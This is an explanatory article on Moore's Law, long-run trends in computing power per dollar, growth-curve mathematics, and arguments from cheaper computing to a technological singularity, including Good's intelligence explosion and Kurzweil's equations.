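# Moore's Law as a century-long trend in computing power per dollar, and whether exponential progress can last

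## What Moore's Law says and how growth curves are read

Moore's Law is the observation that the number of components on the most cost-effective computer chip doubles at a regular interval. It is named after Gordon Moore, a chemist who ran research at Fairchild Semiconductor and co-founded the chipmaker Intel in 1968. Moore put the interval at one year in 1965 and at two years in 1975. A chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of silicon that carries a whole electronic circuit. Its components are mostly transistors, which act as tiny switches, along with others such as resistors and diodes.

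Later writers restated the observation as a trend in how much computing a dollar buys. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson trace that trend back to the mechanical calculators of the 1890s and expect it to continue after chips stop improving. Critics argue that such growth must level off, or that society will curb it.

### Moore's two statements

In the early 1960s integrated circuits were expensive, and the armed forces bought most of them. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) argued that they would become the cheap way to make electronics. Putting more components on the same piece of silicon spreads the expense, so at first doubling the number of components nearly halves the cost of each. But a larger circuit is more likely to contain a flaw that ruins it, and past a certain size the losses from spoiled chips outweigh the saving.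 Cost per component therefore follows a U-shaped curve. In 1965 it was lowest at about 50 components per circuit. That number had been roughly doubling each year, and Moore extended the trend for a decade, to 65,000 components in 1975.

The evidence was thin, since Moore's graph had only five points (Mollick, 2006). Moore later told Scientific American (*Gordon E. Moore*) that precision had not mattered to the argument. Tom Halfhill noted in Microprocessor Report (2004) that ten doublings from 50 give 51,200, not Moore's 65,000. The larger figure does follow if one starts from the single transistor of 1959, since sixteen doublings of one give 65,536.

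Ten years later, chips had roughly matched the forecast, and Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, broke down the growth since 1959 by cause. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for about 32. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", meaning designs that wasted less of the silicon. Moore did not expect improvements in chip size and line width to end soon, but thought cleverness could add at most another factor of four, because the newest memory chips, called charge-coupled devices, had almost no empty space left to fill. Chip size and line width alone had supplied a little over nine doublings in sixteen years, or one every 1.7 years. Moore expected the pace to slow to about one doubling every two years by 1980.

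Moore predicted the slope correctly but got the timing wrong. Charge-coupled memories failed commercially because background radiation corrupted their contents, so the slowdown came almost at once and component counts ended up lower than he had forecast. Mollick concludes that "Moore's Law" is several laws that replaced one another as the industry changed. He also found that the early graphs look smoother than the history was. Moore plotted only chips close to the limit of what factories could make, and left 1965 to 1968 blank because no product came near it. Robert Noyce, Intel's other founder, reprinted the graph for general readers in 1977 without that qualification. Still, the selection of points cannot account for growth on this scale. Transistor counts have doubled about every two years for more than half a century, according to Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023).

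Neither statement contains the "18 months" of popular accounts. *Moore's Law to rule for another decade* (Kanellos, 2003) quotes Moore telling an audience of chip engineers, "House said 18 months, not me." David House, an Intel executive, had estimated that the changes Moore described in 1975 would double computer performance, rather than the number of transistors, every 18 months. Halfhill says instead that people took the midpoint between 12 and 24 months. Moore's account is more believable because it names a person and gives a reason.

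The choice of doubling interval matters a great deal over a few decades. Starting from 50 components in 1965, Halfhill calculated that a chip would have 37 million by 2004 if the count doubled every 24 months, 3.3 billion if it doubled every 18 months and 27 trillion if it doubled every 12 months. Intel's 2004 Pentium M processor had 170 million.

### Five quantities that go by one name

Transistors per chip is the measure closest to the one Moore used. Intel's *Press Kit* still defines the law as a doubling of that number every two years "with minimal rise in cost". The largest counts have grown enormously, and Live Science's *Science history* mentions a 2024 chip with 4 trillion transistors.

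Chip speed is the number of operations a chip carries out each second. Adding transistors usually raises it, but speed can also rise while the number of transistors stays the same. Intel's 486 processor ran 20 million instructions per second in 1989, and a version released two years later ran 41 million. Mollick points out that both had the same number of transistors.

Price-performance is the number of calculations per second that one inflation-adjusted dollar buys. Kurzweil's and Jurvetson's charts show this quantity, and most of what follows concerns it. Measuring it requires deciding what counts as a calculation. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) counts operations on 32-bit numbers, which carry about seven decimal digits. The research group Epoch AI uses bit-operations per second, which is operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each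 number. A chip that performs a trillion 8-bit operations a second scores 8 trillion, as does one that performs half a trillion 16-bit operations a second. Many newer chips run fastest on short, less precise numbers, and a 32-bit measure doesn't capture that extra speed.

Total compute, meaning all the computing capacity bought or in use, depends on spending as well as price-performance. The stock of capacity is easily confused with the yearly additions to it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the stock of AI computing at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI estimates that this stock tripled in 2025, while the capacity installed that year was 2.7 times the capacity installed in 2024.

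Training compute is the total number of operations in a single training run of an AI model. It has grown the fastest. For the leading language models, it has risen fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), while computing performance per dollar has risen 49 percent a year since 2023. Developers can enlarge a training run by buying better chips, using more of them, or running them for longer.

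Total computing capacity and the compute used to train a model can both grow quickly while price-performance stays flat. Suppose a dollar buys 100 units of computing capacity both this year and next, and buyers spend $1 billion this year and $3 billion next year. New capacity triples, and the total in use grows from 100 billion units to 400 billion. If a company trains a model for one month on $10 million worth of chips, and a year later trains its successor for two months on $30 million worth, the second model uses six times as much compute.

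According to Epoch AI, quarterly spending on AI chips rose about sevenfold between the first quarter of 2023 and the second quarter of 2024, from $3.8 billion to $26.9 billion in 2025 dollars, while performance per dollar rose about 6 percent. The computing power bought each quarter grew more than sevenfold, nearly all of it because of the extra spending. A chart of total compute over those months would look like rapid progress under Moore's Law, even though the price of computing had hardly fallen.

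### Doubling times and logarithmic scales

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. Its doubling time is then constant. If it grows by a fraction r each year, the doubling time in years is

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + r)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For 49 percent a year, r is 0.49, and 0.693 divided by 0.399 gives 1.7 years. Running the formula backwards, a doubling every two years means growth of 41 percent a year, and a doubling every 18 months means 59 percent. After ten years the first has multiplied the quantity by 32 and the second by about 100.

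Published growth rates are sometimes continuous, meaning that they compound at every instant, and the doubling time is then ln 2 / r. Mollick reports that the density of memory chips improved 31 percent a year from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s and equates this with a doubling about every 26 months. The formula above gives 31 months, but 31 percent and 26 months roughly agree if the rate is continuous.

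On a logarithmic chart, equal distances up the vertical axis represent equal factors, not equal amounts as on an ordinary chart, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 1,000 to 10,000. A quantity that grows exponentially multiplies by the same factor every year, so it rises the same distance each year and forms a straight line. A steeper line means a shorter doubling time. If the line bends upward, growth is faster than exponential, and if it bends downward, growth is slowing in percentage terms.

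The same compression can hide large differences. On a chart that spans twenty factors of ten, a machine twice as good as another sits only 1.5 percent of the chart's height above it. Points can lie close to a line even when the values they represent differ several-fold, and five years of stagnation may be barely visible on an axis that covers a century.

An exponential curve has no "knee", the place where Kurzweil and others have written that slow growth turns explosive. If a quantity doubles every two years, its curve from 2000 to 2010 is its curve from 1990 to 2000 with every value multiplied by 32, and the two are identical once the vertical axis is rescaled to match. On an ordinary chart, the bend always seems to lie shortly before the right-hand edge, because five doublings before the end the curve was at a thirty-second of its final height. If the chart is extended by ten years, the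 bend moves ten years later too. Computing may well become cheap enough for some new use at a particular date, but that date depends on what the use requires and doesn't mark a turning point in the curve.

### Growth with a ceiling and growth without one

An S-curve does have a special point. Its usual form is the logistic curve:

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−a(t − t0)))

X(t) is the quantity at time t, and e is a constant, about 2.718. M is the ceiling, which X approaches and never passes. The midpoint t0 is the time at which X reaches half of M and adds the most per year. The number a sets how steep the curve is. Long before the midpoint, the logistic is almost the same as an exponential with a continuous growth rate of a. The growth rate then falls in proportion to the fraction of M that remains, and at any moment it equals a × (1 − X/M).

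That last expression shows why a ceiling is hard to see coming. Suppose price-performance followed a logistic whose early growth was 49 percent a year. It would still be growing at about 48 percent a year at 1 percent of its ceiling, and at about 43 percent a year at 10 percent of its ceiling. The climb from 1 percent of the ceiling to half of it would take under twelve years, yet real price records scatter by much more than that early slowdown in growth. Early data can therefore fit an exponential and a logistic about equally well, and are of very little use for estimating M. The physicist Theodore Modis, who forecasts with logistic curves, still applies them to computing.

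Other curves rise faster than an exponential. In a double exponential, the percentage growth rate grows exponentially, so the doubling time keeps shrinking. A curve with a finite-time singularity reaches infinity at a definite date. The table shows an exponential, a double exponential, a curve with a finite-time singularity, and a logistic, all starting at 1. The exponential doubles at every step, the logistic has a ceiling of 100, and the singularity occurs at step 5.

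| Step | Logistic | Exponential | Double exponential | Finite-time singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 4 | 8 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 8 | 128 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 13.9 | 16 | 32,768 | 5 |
| 5 | 24.4 | 32 | 2.1 billion | infinite |
| 10 | 91.2 | 1,024 | about 9 × 10^307 | no value |

*Formulas, with t for the step: 100 / (1 + 99 × 2^(−t)); 2^t; 2^(2^t − 1); 1 / (1 − t/5).*

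Through step 3, the logistic and the exponential differ by less than 7 percent. The curve that reaches infinity in finite time is the slowest of the four until shortly before its end. It reaches 5 at step 4, 50 at step 4.9 and 500 at step 4.99. The double exponential becomes absurdly large but, like the plain exponential, is finite at every date.

In *Moore's Law is both a prediction and an abstraction*, Jurvetson (2015) reads Kurzweil's chart of price-performance as a double exponential that has held for 110 years. Both accept that any single computing technology, such as the vacuum tube or the integrated circuit, follows an S-curve. Kurzweil describes the long trend as a cascade of these curves, with a new technology taking over as the old one flattens. Modis expects the trend as a whole to flatten too. Moore sided with neither Kurzweil nor Modis on the timing, but Kanellos reported him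 saying in 2003 that "No physical quantity can continue to change exponentially forever."

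## The case for a century of exponential growth in computing per dollar

Moore counted components on integrated circuits, a measure that can't be applied to earlier machines, which had no chips. Jurvetson avoids this problem by treating Moore's Law as "both a prediction and an abstraction". The abstraction restates the progress Moore predicted in more general terms, and Jurvetson considers price-performance the most useful of these. On steve.blog, where he has published versions of the argument since 2009, he writes that chip customers "do not buy transistors". They buy speed and storage, he argues, and only people who work for a chip company have reason to care how many components provide them.

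A relay calculator has no transistors, but its price and speed can be plotted on the same chart as a modern processor's. Price-performance also captures improvements that have little to do with the number of components. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, gives the example of pipelining, in which a processor starts one instruction before finishing the last. He later made the same case for price-performance in a reply to Modis, published with Modis's *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), arguing that it applies to every computing technology, while transistor counts apply to only one.

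### From Moravec's table to Jurvetson's chart

Much of the early data comes from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University who wanted to estimate when a computer as powerful as a human brain would become affordable. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he plotted 150 machines from 1900 to 1997, converting their speeds to millions of instructions per second and their prices to 1997 dollars. Students in a New York University class supplied the data for 1987 to 1994, according to the caption of his *Figure from ROBOT* (1998). The points curve upward on a logarithmic scale. Moravec estimated that after the Second World War computing power per dollar doubled every two years, shortening to every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months by the late 1990s.

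Kurzweil published a similar chart in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. His 2001 essay describes a version with 49 "famous" calculators and computers, which also curves upward. He calculated that the doubling time fell from three years between 1910 and 1950 to two years between 1950 and 1966, and to one year after that. His 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* has an updated chart, whose source list, *Moore's Law The Fifth Paradigm*, includes Moravec's data.

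Jurvetson first saw the chart in Kurzweil's 1999 book and has since added newer machines. After he posted *Moore's Law over 120 Years* (steve.blog, 2016), a reader noticed that a machine from 2008 now appeared at about 2004. Jurvetson laid the new chart over the old one and thought they matched, but after the reader sent a picture, he found that he had distorted the new chart while enlarging it for a slide.

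Kurzweil drew on Moravec, and Jurvetson on Kurzweil, so the three charts don't independently confirm one another. *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), by the research group AI Impacts, examines four long-run records of computing prices and traces two of them to Moravec's data. A third, by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, uses a different dataset and shows instructions per second per dollar rising tenfold every 5.6 years, or doubling every 1.7 years. The rapid growth since the 1940s therefore doesn't depend on Moravec's figures. AI Impacts calls the growth in the decades before the 1940s "ambiguous and small".

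### The five technologies

Kurzweil divides the history of computing into five technologies and counts Moore's Law as the fifth. The figures below, from Moravec's table, give calculations per second for each $1,000 a machine cost, in 1997 dollars.

| Technology | Machine | Year | Calculations per second per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electromechanical | Hollerith tabulator | 1908 | 0.000027 |
| Relay | Zuse 3 | 1941 | 0.0041 |
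| Vacuum tube | ENIAC | 1946 | 0.67 |
| Transistor | IBM 7090 | 1959 | 23 |
| Integrated circuit | Data General Nova | 1969 | 3,700 |
| Integrated circuit | Gateway G6-200 | 1997 | 119 million |

Hollerith's machines, first used for the 1890 US census, read punched cards electrically and counted with mechanical dials. The 1908 model cost the equivalent of $694,000 and did about one calculation every 54 seconds. The German engineer Konrad Zuse built the Zuse 3 from relays, in which an electromagnet opens or closes a switch, so only a small contact has to move. It did two calculations a second and cost $499,000.

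A vacuum tube has no moving parts except electrons. ENIAC, an American computer with thousands of tubes, did 2,890 calculations a second and cost $4.3 million. A transistor does the same job as a tube in a piece of solid material and can be far smaller. The IBM 7090, which used individual transistors, did 326,000 calculations a second but cost $14.2 million.

The Nova, built from integrated circuits, was only about a third as fast as the IBM 7090, but it cost $32,100, so each dollar bought 160 times as much computing. That is one of the largest price-performance gains in the series, though a chart of the fastest machines would show a step backward.

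From the Hollerith tabulator to the Gateway personal computer, computing power per dollar rose by a factor of about 4.5 trillion, or 42 doublings in 89 years, one every 2.1 years. The individual figures are rough. Sandberg, commenting on Moravec's paper, warned that instructions per second are a poor way to compare very different machines and that most such estimates are accurate only to the nearest factor of ten. An error that large would change the total by only about three doublings.

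The early years are the weak part of the record, and nearly all the growth came after 1941. By Moravec's figures, a person calculating by hand in 1892 did three times as much per dollar as the 1908 tabulator. He credits prewar calculators with a thousandfold gain in speed over hand calculation, but the Zuse 3, the best machine in his table up to 1941, did only about 50 times as much per dollar as hand calculation.

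### Seventy doublings in 128 years

Jurvetson's 2024 chart covers a gain of 10^21, a billion trillion, over 128 years. The number of doublings is the logarithm of the gain divided by the logarithm of 2:

21 / 0.301 ≈ 70

Seventy doublings in 128 years is an average of one every 1.8 years. The gain is a round number, and the last point on the chart is a prediction for 2026 about a chip from Mythic, in which Jurvetson has invested. Neither affects the average much, since a gain ten times smaller would give a doubling time of 1.9 years.

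The pace of doubling increased over the century. In steve.blog's *122 Years of Moore's Law Tesla AI Update* (2021), Jurvetson wrote that price-performance had doubled every year for the past 35 years. His chart at the time covered a gain of 10^19, or 63 doublings. If 35 of those came in the last 35 years, the other 28 took about 87 years, or roughly three years each, which agrees with Kurzweil's figure for 1910 to 1950. Both men call the curve a double exponential because of this acceleration. Epoch AI measured a doubling time of 1.7 years for AI chips since 2023, which is close to the long-run average but slower than one doubling a year.

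Jurvetson advises businesses to assume that the trend will continue for another 20 years. A dollar would then buy about 2,000 times as much computing as it does now if the doubling time is 1.8 years, or a million times as much if it is one year.

### What the chart leaves out

Jurvetson plots only the machines with the best price-performance of their day. He says thousands of "invisible dots" lie below them, including everything Intel made in the 15 years before 2024. He made the same point in a talk to students, Stanford eCorner's *Ray Kurzweil's Optimistic Prognosis for Technology* (2009), where he called the plotted dots the frontier of what humans can compute.

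The argument for this choice is that the chart is meant to show what is possible. If someone sells a bad computer, buyers can still choose a good one. An average over all machines would also depend on which failures historians happened to record. The Harvard Mark 2 came out in 1947, a year after ENIAC, and delivered less than a hundredth as much computing per dollar. Including it would make technology appear to have gone backward just because one team had built a worse machine.

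Leaving out weak machines is reasonable for a chart of the frontier, and it can't create a gain of 10^21. But it limits what the chart shows about ordinary buyers, who may own computers several years behind the best.

The word "frontier" also fits the later points better than the early ones. Moravec included good and bad machines alike, and Kurzweil picked famous ones. The 1908 tabulator was worse value than a clerk with a pencil. Both Moravec's table and Jurvetson's chart include the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed in the 1830s and never finished. Moravec dates it to 1910. A reader of steve.blog's *Moore's Law over 125 Years* (2023) asked why it appeared at about 1898 and got no answer, but Jurvetson had told another reader in 2021 that construction ran from 1890 to 1910.

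### Why one technology follows another

Kurzweil and Jurvetson agree with their critics that every computing technology follows an S-curve. Kurzweil argues that a technology's levelling off leads to its replacement, because engineers and investors then have a reason to adopt an alternative they could previously ignore.

Kurzweil's usual example is the vacuum tube. Engineers made tubes smaller through the 1950s until they could shrink them no further, and then transistors took over. A transistor "is not a tiny tube", he said in the *Information Technology Symposium* (2000). It works differently, so the limits on shrinking tubes didn't apply to it.

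Moravec argues that a replacement is usually ready in time because laboratories already have one. In the mid-1970s the finest details on chips were approaching 3 micrometres, barely more than the wavelength of the light used to print them. Experienced engineers wrote that progress was about to end because chips would overheat and stray radiation would corrupt the smaller memory cells. Researchers had been working on solutions for years, but manufacturers paid little attention until they needed them. Manufacturers then switched to light of shorter wavelength, lowered voltages and improved insulation, and progress sped up. The transistor was also adopted slowly. It dates from about 1947, but IBM's 704 of 1955 still used tubes.

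A series of S-curves can add up to an exponential. Suppose each technology levels off at 1,000 times the price-performance of the one before, and a new one matures every 20 years. Price-performance then rises 1,000-fold every 20 years, so it doubles about every two years. But if one replacement takes 40 years to mature instead of 20, the doubling time over that stretch is about four years. The argument therefore depends on replacements arriving regularly and bringing gains of similar size. S-curves don't guarantee either condition, so the evidence has to come from history.

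Kurzweil counts at least four such handovers in computing, which is a small number to generalise from, and not all of them fit his account. Colossus, a British codebreaking machine that used vacuum tubes, appeared in 1943, only four years after the first relay computers in Moravec's table, and provided about 65 times as much computing per dollar as the relay-based Zuse 3. Tubes replaced relays because they were much better, before engineers had time to run out of ways to improve relays.

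The last of the four handovers took place in the 1960s. Moravec's figures give 27 doublings from the Hollerith tabulator to the Nova, which leaves about 43 of the 70 doublings on Jurvetson's chart to integrated circuits. Most of the record is therefore evidence of how far one technology can improve, and weaker evidence of whether another will replace it. Jurvetson would count the shift from general-purpose processors to graphics and AI chips as another handover, but those are all integrated circuits. Kurzweil expected the sixth technology to be three-dimensional circuits, and in 2012 he pointed to stacked memory and image-sensing chips as its beginning.

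### Wars, recessions and the cause of the trend

Jurvetson calls the trend "exogenous to the economy", meaning that its causes lie outside the economy. He argues that although computer companies prospered and failed, the Great Depression, the world wars and later recessions made no meaningful difference to the curve. During the 2009 recession, he told the Stanford students that research in university laboratories was still booming.

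If he is right, spending can't be the main cause, because if it were, a deep slump would slow progress. Another possible cause is that the industry treats Moore's Law as a target. Kurzweil quotes Randy Isaac, then head of basic science at IBM, describing the law as a set of industry expectations and goals. Jurvetson replies that nobody who built a computer before 1965 knew there was a curve to follow. This is a good argument about the early machines, but it is weaker for later ones, since Moravec reports that companies came to take the two-year doubling for granted and tried to beat it.

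The remaining explanation is some cause within technology itself. Jurvetson suggests that inventions are combinations of earlier inventions. Ten ideas can form 1,024 groupings, counting the empty one, and an eleventh idea doubles the number. But most groupings are useless and people can try only a few, so the count doesn't predict any particular rate of progress. Kurzweil emphasises feedback, in which engineers use today's computers to design better ones, and he has written equations for it. Jurvetson also argues that cheaper computing makes economies grow, which reverses the usual account of cause and effect.

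The evidence that growth was independent of war and depression is weaker than the chart makes it look. Moravec's table has no machines between 1911 and 1919, and none between 1929 and 1938. The First World War and most of the Depression fall into these gaps, so a slowdown in either period wouldn't be visible. The first machine after the second gap, the Zuse 1 of 1938, delivered less computing per dollar than a Burroughs calculator from 1929.

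The Second World War, by contrast, clearly affected the trend. Price-performance rose about 160-fold in the five years between the Zuse 3 and ENIAC, and Moravec himself says the pace quickened with the electronic computers of the war. The US Army paid for ENIAC, and Colossus was a British government project.

Jurvetson's claim holds up better for ordinary recessions. The best figure in Moravec's table rose by less than 60 percent in the seven years before 1980, then thirteenfold from 1980 to 1982, while the American economy was in and out of recession. Companies usually design and finance a computer well before they sell it, so a short slump may have little effect on the machines that appear during it. A long fall in research spending could slow the trend, just as wartime spending seems to have sped it up.

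## The argument from cheaper computing to a singularity

If a dollar keeps buying more computing, a cheap machine will eventually perform as many calculations per second as a human brain. Kurzweil expects machines to match people and then far exceed them, leading to a "singularity" around 2045. The statistician I. J. Good reached a similar conclusion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) without relying on falling computing prices. He argued that a machine better than people at designing machines would design a still better one, and so on. Writers often combine the two arguments, but their premises differ, and a slowdown in computing would weaken Kurzweil's much more than Good's.

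### Definitions of the singularity

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no defined value, often because it goes to infinity. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam used the word for technology in 1958, recalling a conversation with John von Neumann about accelerating progress that seemed to approach "some essential singularity" in human history. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge made the term popular. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) applied it to the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge noted that nothing has to become infinite at that point.

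Kurzweil has defined the singularity in several ways. In 2001 he described it as technological change so fast and profound that it is a "rupture in the fabric of human history". In his 2012 reply to Modis, he described it as a time when people greatly enhance their minds by merging with the technology they have made. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he added that this merger would happen through nanotechnology that connects the brain to layers of artificial neurons in the cloud.

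In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) distinguishes a loose sense of the word, in which ever-faster change has unpredictable consequences, from a strict one, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. He uses it for Good's chain of machines designing better machines, whether or not anything becomes infinite. Sandberg (2010) lists nine meanings in *An overview of models of technological singularity*. One, which he links to Modis, is the midpoint of an S-curve, where growth begins to slow, so even someone who expects progress to level off can predict a singularity in this sense.

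### Good's intelligence explosion

Good had sketched the argument three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He supposed that engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. For many times the money, they could probably build one with a baby's latent intelligence, and for a little more, one with the baby Newton's. They could then teach the machine how it worked and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978. He accepted that machine intelligence might have a limit, but thought it "odds on" that there was none.

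Good's 1965 paper defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make.

Chalmers breaks the argument into three premises:

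1. Before long, there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person.
2. If there is such AI, AI more intelligent than any person will follow soon after.
3. If there is AI of that kind, AI far beyond it will follow soon after. Chalmers suggests a gap like the one between the most intelligent human and a mouse.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise also assumes that no disaster, lack of interest or deliberate ban gets in the way.

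For the first premise, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to build a working copy. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people who plan ahead should be able to produce it faster. Whether the second premise holds depends on how engineers build the AI. They can improve a learning algorithm or train it for longer, but a more exact copy of a brain is still only as intelligent as the original. Researchers could, however, run the copy faster or study it to find a better method.

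The third premise relies on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation of machines is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, the 49th is more than 100 times as intelligent as the starting point. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, every machine still designs a better one, but the total gain never exceeds about 21 percent. Repeated improvement, the "and so on" in Good's argument, is therefore not enough to produce an explosion.

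Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, but he expects gains to grow, if anything. He argues that Alan Turing was only a little more capable than an average person, yet could design a computer when the average person could design nothing important. This is weak evidence, because Turing built on the work of many others and comparing two people doesn't show how returns change over many generations. The philosopher David Thorstad has since argued against the premise in detail.

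A related argument concerns speed. Suppose that computers double in speed after every two years of design work, and that machines with human-level ability take over the designing. After two years they run twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of work takes one year, then six months, then three. The total is

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

and speed would become infinite at the end of it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, put the argument this way in 1996, and the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff had made a version of it in 1985. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and points out that it could happen without machines becoming any more intelligent, just as an intelligence explosion could happen without faster hardware.

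Solomonoff's model also includes spending on AI, which, in Sandberg's summary, adds machines to the community of computer scientists. A larger community makes computing per dollar double faster. If the doubling time is four years when machines reach near-human ability, the model goes to infinity in under five years at one level of spending, and in a little over 21 years at a hundredth of that level. Both versions of the speed argument assume that there is always a faster chip to design. Chalmers accepts that physics rules this out, but thinks machines could still far exceed human speed before reaching the limit.

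### Kurzweil's equations

Kurzweil turns his feedback argument into equations in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*. He writes V for price-performance and W for the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers. The model starts with two equations:

V = c1 × W

dW/dt = c2 × V

Here c1 and c2 are constants, and dW/dt is the rate at which knowledge grows. According to the upper equation, twice the knowledge gives twice the price-performance. According to the lower one, twice the price-performance makes knowledge accumulate twice as fast. Substituting one into the other gives

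dW/dt = c1 × c2 × W

W = W0 × e^(c1 × c2 × t)

where W0 is the knowledge at the start. Knowledge grows exponentially, and so does price-performance.

The result depends on returns never diminishing at either step. If doubling price-performance sped up discovery by only 41 percent, dW/dt would be proportional to the square root of W. Knowledge would then grow roughly as the square of time, and each doubling would take longer than the last.

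The price record can't establish that this feedback exists, because a model without it produces the same curve. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) assumes that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computer speed, so speed V grows exponentially with knowledge W (V = e^W). He also assumes that a fixed number of people add knowledge at a steady rate without help from computers. Knowledge then grows linearly with time t (W = t) and speed grows exponentially (V = e^t), which Moravec calls "a regular Moore's law".

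Kurzweil needs something more to explain why the doubling time shortened. He adds N, the resources that society devotes to computing, and assumes that they grow exponentially:

N = c3 × e^(c4 × t)

dW/dt = c2 × N × V

N multiplied by V is total compute, so knowledge now grows in proportion to all the computing in use. Replacing V and N gives

dW/dt = c1 × c2 × c3 × e^(c4 × t) × W

W = W0 × exp((c1 × c2 × c3 / c4) × e^(c4 × t))

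where exp(x) means e^x and W0 is now just a constant that sets the scale. The growth rate of W itself rises exponentially, at the rate c4, so the curve is a double exponential. All of the acceleration comes from N. If resources stayed constant, the model would return to a plain exponential.

Kurzweil assumes that resources, N, grow at their own steady pace, and doesn't derive this growth from the rest of the model. Sandberg questions this assumption because better technology could be expected to increase resources. Kurzweil himself writes that the growing power of technology makes the economy grow. But if N rises in proportion to W, then dW/dt is proportional to W², and W becomes infinite at a definite date.

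### Why Kurzweil rejects infinite growth

The square is one case of a general rule. Suppose that

dW/dt = W^a

with a greater than 1, and that W starts at 1. Dividing both sides by W^a and integrating gives

W = 1 / (1 − (a − 1) × t)^(1/(a − 1))

The expression in the large bracket falls to zero at t = 1/(a − 1), where W becomes infinite. This happens at t = 1 when a = 2, at t = 10 when a = 1.1, and at t = 100 when a = 1.01. Moravec had expected that a singularity would require a larger exponent, but in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003) he writes that for any exponent even slightly above 1 "there is a singularity, just far away".

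Each doubling takes less time than the last by a fixed proportion, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. Each takes half as long as the one before when a is 2, and about 93 percent as long when a is 1.1. Under exponential growth, all doublings take equally long, so infinitely many of them would take forever.

Kurzweil's account of innovation suggests an exponent above 1. He calls V = c1 × W conservative because independent inventions multiply one another's effects. If a better circuit and a better algorithm each double performance, together they quadruple it. Moravec's V = e^W expresses the same idea. If computers do all the research, so that dW/dt = V, it leads to a singularity in finite time. Moravec later came to think this formula was too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete.

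Kurzweil's objection is physical. He finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine when matter and energy appear to be finite, and he thinks the historical data fit a double exponential. He therefore suggests another equation:

dW/dt = W + W × ln W

The logarithm represents a network effect. Kurzweil argues that if the internet doubles in size, it becomes more useful to each user, but not twice as useful. Moravec's solution for a start at W = 1 is the double exponential exp(e^t − 1). Squaring the logarithm is enough to restore the singularity.

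Finite matter and energy are a good reason to reject infinity, but they give little reason to prefer a double exponential over a curve that heads for infinity when describing the next few decades. Sandberg defends the second kind of model on the ground that it could describe growth accurately until growth came close to a physical limit. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil calls "singularity" a metaphor and writes that "exponential growth does not imply infinity".

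### From the fitted curve to 2045

Kurzweil takes his dates from a curve fitted to twentieth-century machines. It gives S, the calculations per second that $1,000 buys:

S = 10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00)

For 1900, the exponent of 10 is 6 − 11, or −5, so $1,000 buys about one calculation every 28 hours. For 2000, it is 20.4 − 11, or 9.4, so $1,000 buys about 2.5 billion calculations a second. The growth rate increases by a factor of 20.40/6.00, or 3.4, each century, so the doubling time falls from 4.1 years in 1900 to 1.2 years in 2000 and eight months in 2049.

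This curve has the same mathematical form as the model with growing resources, so it also implies a value for c4. Resources would have to grow 3.4-fold in a century, or 1.2 percent a year. Actual spending must have grown far faster, since the computer industry barely existed in 1900 and Kurzweil put its resources at about a trillion dollars a year in 2005. Even 5 percent annual growth in resources would have raised the growth rate of price-performance about 130-fold over the century. Kurzweil's resource model therefore doesn't explain his data, although the formula summarises them.

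To get dates from the curve, Kurzweil estimates that simulating what every region of the brain does would take 10^16 calculations per second. He multiplies this by 10 billion people to get 10^26 for the human race. The table compares his dates with the dates we would get if the doubling time had stopped shrinking in 2000, or had been two years from then on.

| What the money buys | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Kurzweil's date | Doubling every 1.2 years from 2000 | Doubling every 2 years from 2000 |
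|---|---|---|---|---|
| One brain for $1,000 | 10^16 | 2023 | 2026 | 2044 |
| One brain for one cent | 10^21 | 2037 | 2046 | 2077 |
| The human race for $1,000 | 10^26 | 2049 | 2066 | 2110 |

*The last two columns start from the formula's value for 2000.*

The growth rate matters more than the size of the brain estimate. Kurzweil also considers simulating every connection between neurons in detail:

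10^11 neurons × 10^3 connections each × 10^2 signals per second × 10^3 calculations per signal = 10^19

This is a thousand times his main estimate, but on his curve it delays a $1,000 brain by only about nine years. With a two-year doubling time, the delay is 20 years. Price-performance has grown more slowly than the curve implies. Kurzweil's 2024 book reports an 11,200-fold gain since 2005, while the curve gives a gain of about 220,000-fold by 2023.

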